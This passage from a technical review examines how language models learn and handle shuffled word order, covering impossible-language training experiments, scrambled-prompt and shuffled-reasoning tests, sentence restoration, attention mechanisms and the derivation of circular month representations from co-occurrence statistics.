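| Even-odd | Every second token, starting with the first, then the rest | my dog the last . old bit man Tuesday |
| Local | The same rearrangement in each window of 3, 5 or 10 tokens (here 3) | dog my old man bit the . last Tuesday |
| Deterministic | One fixed permutation for each sentence length | last the my . bit old Tuesday dog man |
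| Random | A new permutation for each sentence | bit Tuesday the dog . my man old last |

The researchers tested each model on 10,000 new sentences, altered in the same way as its training text. Perplexity was highest for the random shuffle, followed by the three deterministic shuffles, which used different seeds. The local shuffles came next, with lower perplexity for smaller windows. The even-odd shuffle and the local shuffle with windows of three came closest to normal English, which had the lowest perplexity throughout training. Results from models without position embeddings supported the same conclusions.

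Kallini and colleagues plotted these results without printing the values. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later reported GPT-2 perplexities on a 10-million-word version of BabyLM, which follow the same order as in the plot: 23.24 for normal English, 30.28 for the even-odd shuffle, 36.79 for a deterministic shuffle and 42.73 for the random shuffle.

Each GPT-2 model trained on a deterministic shuffle had lower perplexity on that shuffle than on text shuffled with another seed. The models therefore learned at least part of the shuffling rules, but they may not have learned to reverse them. Kallini and colleagues point out that if a few sentence lengths are very common, words with similar functions will often land in the same positions. A model can use this regularity without recovering the original word order.

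The researchers suggest that GPT-2 favours normal English because words that help to predict one another tend to be close together. The even-odd shuffle separates every pair of neighbours by about half a sentence, but makes words that were two places apart adjacent and keeps the words within each half of the shuffled sentence in their original order.

### The phrase probe

Kallini and colleagues also trained a probe to identify types of phrases. The probe requires phrases whose tokens are still next to one another, so they used it only on models trained on milder changes than shuffling. One group of models was trained on text with all or part of each sentence reversed. In the other group's text, a marker for the verb's number and tense came four words or tokens after the verb instead of directly after it. The probe found almost no difference between these models, but this does not show that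 shuffling leaves grammar intact, because the shuffled models were not tested.

The probe was a logistic regression that classified each phrase as one of five types, such as noun phrase or prepositional phrase, from the average of its token vectors. The 10,000 examples were split equally among the types, so guessing would score 20%. The small differences between models changed from one checkpoint to the next. The one clear exception was a model without position embeddings trained on partly reversed sentences, which scored lower than the others for the first 2,000 steps.

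A phrase's words often indicate its type regardless of their order. For example, a phrase containing "the" and "dog" is probably a noun phrase. The probe also receives the phrase's start and end positions. Kallini and colleagues report no bag-of-words baseline, so it is unclear how much grammar the probe requires.

### What a shuffle costs an ideal learner

A model can have higher perplexity on shuffled text because it failed to learn the text's regularities or because the text has fewer of them. Comparing the model with an ideal learner that knows the exact probability of every sentence can separate these explanations. The ideal learner's average loss is the entropy of the text, H, which is the lowest average loss any predictor can achieve. H is measured here in nats (natural-log units).

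Suppose a sentence has *n* different tokens. To predict it, the ideal learner needs to know which tokens it contains and how they are arranged:

H(normal) = H(bag) + H(order | bag)

A random shuffle makes all n! arrangements equally likely, so the second term becomes ln(n!):

H(random shuffle) = H(bag) + ln(n!)

The shuffle therefore adds ln(n!) − H(order | bag). If a bag of words allows only one sensible order, the second term is zero and the shuffle adds the full ln(n!), which is the maximum shown in the table.

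| Tokens in the sentence | ln(n!) | Per token | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 0.96 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 15.1 | 1.51 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 42.3 | 2.12 | 8.3 |

For "dog", "bites" and "man", ln(3!) is 1.79 nats. If the dog bites the man in 99% of the normal sentences with these words and the man bites the dog in the other 1%, the order carries 0.06 nats, so shuffling adds 1.74. For "Sam", "beats" and "John", where each man is equally likely to win, the order carries 0.69 nats, so shuffling adds 1.10.

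The high perplexity of GPT-2 on randomly shuffled text is not evidence that it prefers natural languages, because any competent learner would find that text harder to predict. A random shuffle has no control for this unpredictability, but Kallini and colleagues did include one in their reversed languages. They inserted a marker at a random place in each reversed sentence and at the same place in the normal version, so that it would affect both perplexities equally.

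A deterministic shuffle adds nothing to the entropy. Every normal sentence corresponds to exactly one shuffled sentence of the same length, and the two have the same probability. The order of prediction doesn't matter to an ideal learner either, because the probability of two tokens is the same whichever comes first:

p(a) · p(b | a) = p(b) · p(a | b)

A causal model cannot determine a sentence's length, and therefore which permutation applies, until the sentence ends. It has to account for every length the sentence might have, which makes the computation harder but doesn't raise the lowest achievable loss, provided that the text marks where sentences end. The model also has to learn the permutations, but fixed permutations for all lengths from 1 to 80 contain less than two kilobytes of information.

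The deterministic, local and even-odd shuffles are all reversible. A gap between deterministically shuffled and normal text therefore reveals a limit of the learner, which may lie in its architecture, its size or the amount of training. The informative result in Kallini and colleagues' ranking is that GPT-2 did worse on reversible text when the shuffle mixed words over longer distances.

### When reordering makes text easier to predict

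Some changes to word order lower the entropy of text. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) rearranged noun phrases in English, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese so that determiners, numbers, adjectives and nouns always came in one fixed order. They tried five orders, two of which occur in no known language. GPT-2 had lower average perplexity on all five than on the normal text, although the differences were not significant in Italian, Portuguese or Chinese.

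Forcing every noun phrase into one order makes text more predictable, even when that order is unnatural, so this result doesn't mean that unnatural orders are inherently easier for GPT-2 to predict. English usually puts numbers before adjectives, but it also allows "a beautiful five days", and a fixed order removes such variation. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation and note that even the usual English order, applied without exceptions, gave slightly lower perplexity than normal English. When they shuffled the words inside noun phrases at random, perplexity rose.

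### Conflicting results across languages

Kallini and colleagues studied only English. Two groups repeated the experiment in other languages, training GPT-2 small from scratch on text altered in reversible ways. Yang and colleagues found a preference for natural order, but *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) found no consistent preference.

| | Yang and colleagues | Ziv and colleagues |
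|---|---|---|
| Languages | 12 | 9 |
| Training text | The same sentences in every language, about 10 million words in English | Wikipedia, 90 million tokens per language |
| Tokens | Mostly subwords, from existing tokenizers | Whole words |
| Training steps | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| Gradual increase in learning rate at the start | Yes | No |
| Runs per version | 3 | Apparently 1 |
| Altered versions per language | 9 | 6 |

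Yang and colleagues altered word order in nine ways: three deterministic shuffles of whole sentences, local shuffles with windows of 2, 3, 5 and 10, the even-odd shuffle and full reversal. In 11 of the 12 languages, normal text had lower average perplexity than all nine altered versions at every checkpoint. In Italian, swapping each pair of neighbouring tokens gave slightly lower perplexity than normal text, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.353). In several languages, the gap between normal text and the mildest changes stopped being statistically significant later in training. The gap for full deterministic shuffles was larger.

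Ziv and colleagues compared whole learning curves. For each language and type of alteration, they subtracted the perplexity on altered text from the perplexity on normal text at each checkpoint and averaged the differences. A negative average means that the normal text was easier. The average was negative in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.892). Swapping neighbouring tokens made the text harder in eight of the nine languages. Full reversal and exchanging the first and third tokens of each sentence each did so in only two.

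Counting directions gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one. Exchanging two tokens per sentence leaves most of the text unchanged, so the true difference should be small, and the direction of the measured difference could easily be due to chance. Ziv and colleagues also seem to have trained only one model for each of the 81 combinations of language and version, since they report about 81 hours of computing at roughly an hour per run. With only one run each, they could not measure how much a learning curve varies between seeds.

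However, small differences cannot explain the whole disagreement. Ziv and colleagues also tested a deterministic shuffle of all the words in each sentence, which made prediction clearly harder in the other studies. Yet they report that GPT-2 best matched expectations on the neighbour swap, where it did so in eight of nine languages. The full shuffle must therefore have failed to make the text harder in at least one language. They also report that most pairs of curves nearly coincide.

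Ziv and colleagues list tokenization, the amount of training data and the training settings as possible reasons for the different results. They argue that a real link between what models learn easily and which languages exist should hold despite such changes. This is a fair objection to treating GPT-2 as a model of human learning, but a weaker one to the claim that shuffling makes text harder to learn, because a poorly suited training set-up could hide the difference. No one has yet varied these factors one at a time to see which one matters.

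Both groups also asked the stricter question of whether perplexity separates all natural languages from all altered ones. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell them apart by perplexity, and it reached an F1 score of 0.75. With nine altered versions for each natural one, always answering "altered" would score about 0.47, so perplexity partly separates the two groups. For example, normal Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled in windows of three. Ziv and colleagues found that perplexity varied much more between languages than between versions of the same language, and concluded that GPT-2 does not separate the two groups.

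These pooled comparisons are weak evidence about word order. Perplexity per token depends on how a tokenizer divides words and how many rare words a language has, and these differ between languages even when the sentences have the same meaning. Comparing Arabic with shuffled English mixes these differences with the effect of the shuffle, a problem that comparing two versions of the same language largely avoids.

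### Varying the amount of disorder

The experiments above use a handful of separate shuffles, which makes it hard to say how much more disordered one is than another. Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, replaced them with a continuous scale. They used the Mallows model, which gives each permutation π the probability

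P(π) = exp(−θ · d(π)) / Z

where *d* is the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that restores the original order, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A large positive θ keeps nearly every sentence intact, and a small positive one moves words short distances. At θ = 0, all permutations are equally likely, and a large negative θ reverses the sentence.

With θ = 1, the original order of "dog bites man" has a probability of 49%. "Bites dog man", which is one swap of adjacent words away, has 18%, and the full reversal, three swaps away, has 2%. All the shuffles were deterministic because the researchers drew one permutation from this model for each sentence length. They shuffled whole words, lowercased the text and removed punctuation, which could have revealed where a sentence originally ended.

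The researchers trained 1,400 models of about 50 million parameters on speeches from the European Parliament, covering ten languages, 28 values of θ and five seeds. In every language, the average loss per subword rose steadily as the order became less regular, and peaked around θ = 0. Reversed sentences were almost as easy to learn as normal ones. The loss for a shuffle and its mirror image typically differed by 0.096, which the researchers put at about 6% of the increase caused by fully irregular order.

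These two figures imply that fully irregular order added about 1.6 nats per subword. Randomly shuffling an average English sentence in this corpus, which has about 24 words, could add at most about 2.1. The increase was therefore most of what a random shuffle could cause, although an ideal learner would have shown almost none. Short training may be part of the reason, because each model saw its text only about twice and saw each permutation in a limited number of sentences. But the same amount of training was enough for a model to learn reversed text nearly as well as normal text, so the difficulty came from the irregularity of the order rather than from its difference from the order of a human language.

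Mayer Martins and colleagues also compared shuffling words with shuffling subwords at θ = 0. Shuffling subwords caused a larger loss, especially in languages such as Finnish and Estonian, whose long words split into more pieces. Causal models thus benefit from the local order within intact words, as the shuffled RoBERTa did.

The five languages with free word order, which include Czech and Finnish, lost about as much from shuffling as the five with fixed order, such as English and French (p = 0.55), although one might expect them to suffer less. The researchers found that vocabulary statistics, including how much of the text the most frequent words cover, predicted a language's losses better than word-order type did. When they predicted each language from the other nine, these statistics explained 97% of the variation in loss across languages and values of θ. But all ten curves have a similar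 shape, so even an uninformative statistic explained 85%, and the label "free" or "fixed" explained 94%.

### Larger models that already know English

All these models were small. Jia and colleagues argue that the difficulty disappears with scale, based on GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 3.2 and five sizes of Qwen2.5. The table gives their perplexities on BabyLM, with the increase over normal text in brackets. The last column uses their figures to calculate how much of the cost of a random shuffle a model avoids when the shuffle follows a fixed rule:

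share avoided = 1 − ln(deterministic / normal) / ln(random / normal)

The share is 0% for a model that gains nothing from the rule and 100% for one that predicts deterministically shuffled text as accurately as it predicts normal text.

| Model | Normal | Deterministic shuffle | Random shuffle | Share avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 23.24 | 36.79 (+58.3%) | 42.73 (+83.9%) | 25% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 4.58 | 6.38 (+39.3%) | 8.62 (+88.2%) | 48% |
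| Llama 3.2, 3B | 4.40 | 6.01 (+36.6%) | 8.44 (+91.8%) | 52% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 2.71 | 3.30 (+21.8%) | 3.62 (+33.6%) | 32% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 2.64 | 3.23 (+22.3%) | 3.57 (+35.2%) | 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 2.59 | 3.17 (+22.4%) | 3.54 (+36.7%) | 35% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 2.49 | 3.05 (+22.5%) | 3.47 (+39.4%) | 39% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 2.47 | 2.89 (+17.0%) | 3.44 (+39.3%) | 53% |

The gap for the deterministic shuffle falls from 21.8% in the smallest Qwen model to 17.0% in the largest, while the gap for the random shuffle rises from 33.6% to 39.3%. The deterministic gap stays at about 22% up to 7 billion parameters and drops only with the 14-billion model. The share avoided rises at every step, which supports Jia and colleagues' claim somewhat better. Neither trend has error bars. For the 3-billion Llama model, another of their tables lists a normal perplexity of 5.26 instead of 4.40, and gaps of 40%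 and 78% instead of 37% and 92%. Differences of a few points between models may therefore depend on training details.

Jia and colleagues explain the two trends by semantic coherence, their term for how well a language conveys meaning. They argue that larger models rely more on meaning and less on grammar, and that a random shuffle destroys meaning because no one can undo it. Entropy explains the widening random gap more simply. A better model of English is better at predicting both which words will occur and how they are arranged, but only the first skill helps with randomly shuffled text. As models improve, their predictions therefore improve more on normal text, and the gap widens.

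The larger problem is that the Llama and Qwen models that Jia and colleagues fine-tuned had already learned English during pretraining, on about 9 trillion and 18 trillion tokens respectively. Such a model only has to learn how the shuffle rearranges a language it already knows. The larger Qwen models had probably learned more about English than the smaller ones from the same amount of pretraining text, so their advantage may come from size, from better knowledge of English or from both. Training models of several sizes from scratch on the shuffled text would separate these effects.

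The perplexities also look too low. Even if a model were given the ten different tokens in a sentence, its average loss on a random ordering of them would be at least 1.51 nats per token, a perplexity of 4.5. BabyLM sentences average about ten words, yet Qwen's perplexities on the random shuffle are between 3.44 and 3.62. This may be because the averages include very predictable tokens, such as padding after short sentences. Including them would shrink the percentage gaps and make them hard to compare between model families, but it would leave the share avoided unchanged, because both logarithms would shrink by the same factor.

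Jia and colleagues conclude that large models master impossible languages if the altered text keeps its meaning. Their measurements roughly support this for reversed sentences and displaced verb markers, where the largest Qwen model's gaps were below 3%. But the 17% gap for deterministic shuffles of whole sentences is considerable for a model with 14 billion parameters and prior knowledge of English.

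### Why prediction shows losses that classification hides

The word-shuffled RoBERTa kept 84% of the benefit of pretraining on tasks such as inference and paraphrase detection, even though GPT-2 had trouble with shuffled text. The two results are compatible because Sinha and colleagues measured how much pretraining on shuffled text helps with other tasks in normal English, while Kallini and colleagues measured how well a model learns to predict the shuffled text. A model can predict shuffled sentences badly and still learn from them that "dog", "bites" and "vet" are related.

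Predicting the next token also requires far more information than classifying a sentence pair. A three-way label carries at most ln 3, or 1.1 nats, per pair. On Jia and colleagues' figures, GPT-2 lost 0.46 nats per token on the deterministic shuffle, or 4.6 nats over ten tokens. Much of that loss may concern details that rarely affect a label, such as whether the next word is "the" or "of". Every such error raises perplexity, but accuracy changes only when the model picks a different label.

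Fine-tuning on examples in normal order also hides losses caused by training on shuffled text, and the causal models were not fine-tuned this way. None of the five studies fine-tuned its shuffled models for classification, so no one knows whether a GPT-2 trained on shuffled text would do as well on GLUE as the shuffled RoBERTa did.

Mayer Martins and colleagues suggest that causal models may be more sensitive to word order than masked models because they see only the preceding words. This is plausible because order mattered more in Lasri and colleagues' artificial language when more words were missing, and a causal model is missing half the sentence on average. But the evidence that masked models are insensitive to order comes mostly from classification tasks, so it doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the task. Pretraining on shuffled text did make Sinha and colleagues'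 masked models worse at predicting words in normal text.

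## Large language models given scrambled prompts

Fine-tuned classifiers often gave the same labels when researchers shuffled the words in test sentences. They may have ignored word order or inferred the original order from the words. Large language models can also handle some scrambled prompts, possibly for the same reasons.

Good scores on scrambled prompts can't distinguish between these explanations, since both lead to the right answer whenever the words allow only one sensible arrangement. Asking the model to write out the original sentence doesn't distinguish between them either, because a model that can restore a sentence on request may not do so when it answers a question about it.

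A better test keeps the words fixed and varies how hard the scramble is to undo. A model that ignores order should give the same answer to every arrangement, while one that restores order should do worse as less of the original order remains, and should fail on prompts it can't restore. However, a model might also do better on milder scrambles by using the surviving order without repairing the rest. Distinguishing this from restoration would require examining the model's internal representations.

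An early study in this line, *Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023), shuffled all the letters inside each word of recent news texts but left the words in order. When GPT-4 was asked to restore the text, its output needed 95% fewer character edits to match the original than the scrambled version did. When GPT-4 answered questions about the scrambled text, it kept 87.8% of the accuracy that readable text added over a version made of random letters. Undoing this scrambling is easier than undoing a word shuffle in one respect, since scrambled letters usually fit only one word and the surrounding words are still in order.

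*Word Order's Impacts* (2024) describes a test in which ChatGPT had to restore or continue text with scrambled word order. ChatGPT did worse the more the text was scrambled, so it did not ignore order altogether. But it sometimes added or removed words when told not to, which lowered its scores for a reason unrelated to order.

### Expressions with only one correct order

Chen and colleagues found that the same words can have several correct arrangements, which makes a restored sentence hard to score. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. One of them, literally "topple state, topple city", describes an extremely beautiful woman.

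Their test, OrderProbe, contains 3,543 such expressions. Native speakers removed any that had several accepted forms or whose characters could form another established expression. Four characters can be arranged in 24 ways, so each expression yields 23 scrambles, for a total of 81,489. An answer counts as a recovery only if it matches the original exactly.

Kang and colleagues tested twelve models between October 2025 and January 2026. The table shows the percentage of expressions recovered with a basic prompt, a step-by-step reasoning prompt, and a prompt with three worked examples.

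| Model | Basic prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B | 31.1 | 31.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen-3-VLThink | 30.9 | 48.4 | 61.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 41.6 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 23.3 | 37.7 | 35.3 |
| GLM-4VThink | 21.6 | 30.1 | 31.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.1 | 62.2 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.6 | 27.7 | 37.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 21.6 | 35.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17.1 | 18.0 | 28.8 |
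| Qwen-3-8B | 15.8 | 12.6 | 39.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 12.6 | 18.7 | 18.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.2 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Average | 21.0 | 31.2 | 36.8 |

The first column probably understates what the models can do. Kang and colleagues write that the models had to give both the restored expression and its meaning, but the basic prompt they print asks only for the meaning. When they asked only for the restored expression, on a sample of 200 inputs, recovery rose to 43.5%. Stronger models have since appeared.

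People did better on samples of the same inputs, recovering 88.6% of the expressions in Simplified Chinese, 84.1% in Traditional Chinese, 72.8% in Japanese and 46.5% in Korean. With the basic prompt, the models averaged 25.2%, 20.3%, 19.7% and 5.7%, respectively. The models' Korean score is barely above the 4.3% expected from picking one of the other 23 arrangements at random. Korean characters spell syllables, so each one reveals less about the expression's meaning than a Chinese character does.

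Comparing scrambles of the same expression gives the most useful evidence on whether models ignore word order or restore it. If the original is ABCD, DBAC keeps none of its adjacent pairs, ABDC keeps one and CDAB keeps two. Kang and colleagues also separated the expressions that a model explained well in normal order from those it explained poorly. The table gives the percentage recovered.

| Model's explanation of the unscrambled expression | No pair intact | One pair intact | Two pairs intact |
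|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 18.4 | 28.8 | 40.2 |
| Poor | 4.8 | 7.6 | 13.1 |

Recovery more than doubled as the number of intact pairs rose from none to two, so the models were using the order that remained. A model that ignored the order of the four characters would recover an expression equally often from every scramble. Using the remaining order doesn't require much skill, because two pairs stay intact only when the expression is cut once and the two parts are exchanged. A program that always made such a cut at random and exchanged the parts would restore a third of these scrambles. Knowing the expression matters at least as much as using the remaining order, since models that couldn't explain the expression were close to chance when no pair survived.

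Memory explains only part of the success. Recovery averaged 30.2% for common expressions and 9.9% for rare ones. Kang and colleagues also made up expressions from related characters and gave each a correct order. The models recovered 16.8% of these, compared with 30.4% of real expressions in the same test. That comparison is less reliable because an invented expression may have more than one reasonable order.

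Scrambling usually seems to have made models' explanations less accurate in the tests by Kang and colleagues, although they emphasise that models often give a plausible meaning without recovering the order. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average accuracy of the explanations was 0.83 for unscrambled expressions and 0.46 for scrambled ones. In a check of the scoring method, correct explanations scored about 0.8 and overly literal ones 0.44. For example, Qwen-3-8B explained a scramble of "topple state, topple city" as the fall of a country and its cities. The meaning of such an expression is not the sum of its characters' meanings, so a model that fails to recognise it has few other clues to its meaning, whereas the words of an ordinary sentence give more clues even when scrambled.

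### Answers read from shuffled reasoning

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, had three models write such chains, then gave each model its own chains back in shuffled order. They added the words "Thus, the answer is" to make the model answer immediately. Otherwise, it could ignore the shuffled chain and solve the problem again.

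The main test was AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition math problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each model generated ten chains per problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Chain given to the model | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.0 | 91.3 | 88.7 |
| Lines shuffled | 78.0 | 90.9 | 89.7 |
| All words shuffled | 77.7 | 62.2 | 89.7 |
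| All tokens shuffled | 1.3 | 3.3 | 16.3 |
| Random words | 0.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| No chain | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

The random words came from the chain's vocabulary, with the same frequencies. The models therefore needed the chain's actual words, but two of the three performed practically as well when those words were in random order. Chen, Liao and colleagues conclude that models process a chain more like an unordered set of constraints than like a proof.

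However, reading an answer from a finished chain differs from reasoning. The model had already worked through the problem in order, and the question was not shuffled. The chain also usually contained the answer. In the paper's printed example, the correct answer is 70, and the chain states it seven times, in phrases such as "Thus answer 70". Shuffling the words separates "answer" from "70" but leaves the number in the text. Shuffling the tokens may not preserve the number, because it can run the digits of neighbouring numbers together.

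Chen, Liao and colleagues masked every occurrence of the answer in GPT-OSS's chains to measure how much the models relied on finding it there. Accuracy fell from 91.3% to 73.3%, or to 71.3% when they also shuffled the lines. GPT-OSS could therefore often work out the answer from the remaining steps, even with the lines out of order. Some of those steps leave very little to work out, such as "the required sum is 21+49", which would remain in the printed example.

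They did not combine masking with the word shuffle, the most important condition here, so the 62% to 90% accuracy on word-shuffled chains could come mostly from picking out a number already in the chain. Even a positive result would need careful interpretation. If the shuffling program splits text at spaces, "21+49" counts as one word and keeps its internal order, much as intact words kept their subwords in order in the shuffled RoBERTa corpus.

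The models did not simply choose the most frequent number. The printed chain mentions 56 more often than the answer, 70, because the solution depends on the divisors of 56. When Chen, Liao and colleagues inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the true answer occurred, GPT-OSS's accuracy on word-shuffled chains stayed between 61% and 65%. They take this as evidence that relations between the numbers guide the model to the answer. GPT-OSS may instead have rejected 123 and recognised the true answer by judging which number fit the question.

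The claim that the prose in a chain is redundant holds only when the chain is in order. Removing all letters lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy by 1.3 points on the original chains, but from 62.2% to 37.3% on word-shuffled chains. Words evidently become more useful when the numbers are out of order.

Tolerance was much lower when the answer was a program. On CodeElo, a set of programming problems, shuffling the words reduced accuracy from between 50% and 63% to between 0.25% and 31%. A model can't copy a program from a shuffled chain in the way it can copy a number. On GPQA-Diamond, which has multiple-choice questions in science, the models scored well without any chain, so the fair measure is the share of the chain's benefit that survived:

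share kept = (words shuffled − no chain) / (original − no chain)

This share was 55% for OLMo, 42% for GPT-OSS and 71% for DeepSeek, so order contributed a good deal.

Chen, Liao and colleagues also compared OLMo with its base model, which had no instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions). On word-shuffled AIME chains, the base model scored 78.3% and the tuned model 77.7%. They conclude that OLMo's tolerance of shuffling comes from pretraining. This fits the AIME results, but on programming problems the base model scored 9.9% and the tuned model 0.25%. When the researchers shuffled words only within each line, the gap on these problems widened, with the base model scoring 35.0% and the tuned model 3.9%. Instruction tuning seems to have made OLMo more sensitive to word order on programming problems.

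For AIME, the model more likely ignored the word order than restored it. A chain has hundreds of words, and the model had to answer immediately, so it couldn't write out a corrected version. It may have put a few short phrases back in order, but it is very unlikely to have restored the whole chain.

### Learning to restore shuffled sentences

Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Re-generation* that restoring even one long sentence is difficult for models trained specifically to do it. They started with GPT-2 models that Kallini and colleagues had pretrained on altered English, so that the models could not rely on earlier exposure to normal text. They then fine-tuned each model on 100,000 pairs of altered and normal sentences.

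The alterations were a local shuffle within windows of three tokens, a full shuffle of the sentence, and a partial reversal, in which everything after a marker appeared backwards. The researchers used transcribed speech, which averaged about 12 words per test sentence, and books, which averaged about 47.

They counted how many restored sentences matched the original exactly. They also compared grammatical structure by using a parser to list each word's head and its relation to that head, then computing an F1 score, which is 1 if the restored sentence has exactly the same links as the original.

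| Alteration | Exact match, speech | Exact match, books | F1, speech | F1, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial reversal | 29% | 52% | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Local shuffle | 17% | 25% | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Full shuffle | 23% | 1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |

Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the pattern to information locality, the tendency of related words to appear close together. The local shuffle and the partial reversal keep many related words near one another. A full shuffle moves them apart, and farther apart in longer sentences. After a full shuffle, the average distance between a word and its head was 3.3 positions in the speech and 15.3 in the books.

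The collapse on long sentences supports this explanation, but the results for speech fit it less well. A perfect restorer would never do worse on a local shuffle than on a full one, because it could always shuffle the sentence completely and then restore it. The lower rate of exact matches on local shuffles, 17% against 23%, must therefore come from how these models learned, not from a lack of information in the text. The better results on books may also come from the amount of training text rather than sentence length, since 100,000 sentences from books contain about three times as much text.

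Mohammadi and colleagues also report that related words are closer together in the restored sentences than in the originals. For locally shuffled speech, the average distance was 2.28 positions in the restored sentences and 2.49 in the originals. They attribute this to a bias in the architecture. But the difference nearly disappeared in the books, and they tested only GPT-2, so the evidence for a general bias is weak.

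When long sentences were fully shuffled, the models produced text with an average distance close to that of the originals (3.20 against 3.16) but with few of the right links. Mohammadi and colleagues call such output fluent but unfaithful. "Fluent" overstates its quality, because standard GPT-2 gave the text restored from full shuffles a perplexity of 1,398, compared with 129 for the original text. Still, the result is a reason not to judge restoration by how natural the output looks, since a model can write a plausible sentence from the given words and get the events wrong.

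These models were trained on much less normal English than a current large model, which should restore sentences better, so their failures don't set a limit for larger models. But the failures show that restoring order gets much harder with length, so models that tolerate long, thoroughly shuffled prompts probably don't do it by restoring the order.

### Tolerance and representations of normal text

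A model may also tolerate small disturbances without ignoring order or restoring it. Han and Ji (2025), in *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*, studied the scores that attention gives to earlier words in a Llama model. They found that each score is roughly a sum of two parts:

score ≈ f(query, distance) + g(query, key)

The first part depends on how far away the earlier word is, and the second on its content. The sum had a correlation of 0.959 with the actual scores, which leaves about 8% of their variation unexplained. Because the softmax takes the exponential of each score, the two parts multiply:

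weight ∝ exp(f) · exp(g)

Moving a word a few places changes the first factor but not the second. If the move lowers *f* by 0.1, the word's weight before normalisation falls by about 10%, whatever the word is, and the model can still find it by its content.

Han and Ji moved words up to five places in texts from Qasper, a question-answering dataset. The model's accuracy was 42.5% on the original text, 42.3% with 5% of the tokens moved and 37.4% with half of them moved. It was 37.2% when they instead altered the position values inside the attention layers for half the tokens. Early layers could not have repaired that alteration in advance, so the similar drop in accuracy suggests that the model doesn't repair moved words either. This evidence is weak because the two changes may not be equally disruptive.

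This mechanism explains how a model that represents word order can still tolerate scrambling. Distance affects every score, but the model doesn't depend on each word being in exactly the right place. High accuracy on scrambled prompts is therefore poor evidence that representations formed on normal text contain only co-occurrence statistics. It shows that a task can need little order information when the words are informative. Whether a model represents order has to be tested on intact sentences, for example by checking whether it distinguishes "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", because scrambling removes the original order.

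The reverse inference also fails. A model that restores scrambled sentences must have learned something about normal word order, but Sinha and colleagues argued that it may recover only the most likely order, not the actual one.

Work on scrambled letters suggests how to look for restoration inside a model. *Word Form Matters* (2025) measures how similar a word's representation in each layer is to that of its scrambled form. The two grew more similar in later layers, although less so with heavier scrambling. A test on shuffled words would also need to compare the shuffled sentence with a second arrangement, because any two arrangements of the same words have a lot in common. If a model restores "rock the Sam throws", its later layers should represent the sentence more like "Sam throws the rock" than like "the rock throws Sam". Researchers would then have to remove that difference and see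 whether the model's answers change, since a model might restore the order without using it.

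## Concept geometry derived from co-occurrence counts

The shuffling experiments remove word order and measure what a model loses. Researchers can also start from counts that ignore word order, calculate the representations these counts should produce and check whether models have them. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) does this for concept geometry, the arrangement of related concepts in a model's representation space. Earlier studies had found that in language models' representations, the months of the year lie on a circle and historical years lie along a curve, and that a linear probe can read a city's latitude and longitude from its vector. The paper traces all three patterns to how often pairs of words occur near each other.

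### Why months form a circle

The theory assumes that, after correcting for how common each word is, how strongly two months co-occur depends only on the interval between them. March and April would then co-occur as strongly as October and November, or December and January.

As a small example, suppose each of the four seasons has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each of its two neighbours and 0 with the opposite season.

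| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Word embedding methods look for vectors whose dot products reproduce such a table, and the table's eigenvectors provide them. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per season, that multiplication by the table only rescales. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue. This table has four:

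- (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 2
- (1, 0, −1, 0), with eigenvalue 1
- (0, 1, 0, −1), with eigenvalue 1
- (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 0

The coordinates come from scaling each eigenvector to length one and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The eigenvector of ones gives every season the same coordinate, 0.71, so it doesn't separate them. The two eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues put winter at (0.71, 0), spring at (0, 0.71), summer at (−0.71, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.71), which are four evenly spaced points on a circle. The last eigenvector contributes nothing. The dot product over all the coordinates is 0.5 for winter and spring and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for winter and summer, as in the table.

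With 12 months, the equal pairs are cosine and sine waves. Let C(d) be the similarity of two months *d* months apart, *m* the number of the month, and *n* the number of cycles the wave completes in a year. For *n* from 1 to 5,

λₙ = Σ C(d) · cos(2πnd/12), summed over d = 0 to 11

and the month's two coordinates for that wave are

√(λₙ/6) · cos(2πnm/12) and √(λₙ/6) · sin(2πnm/12)

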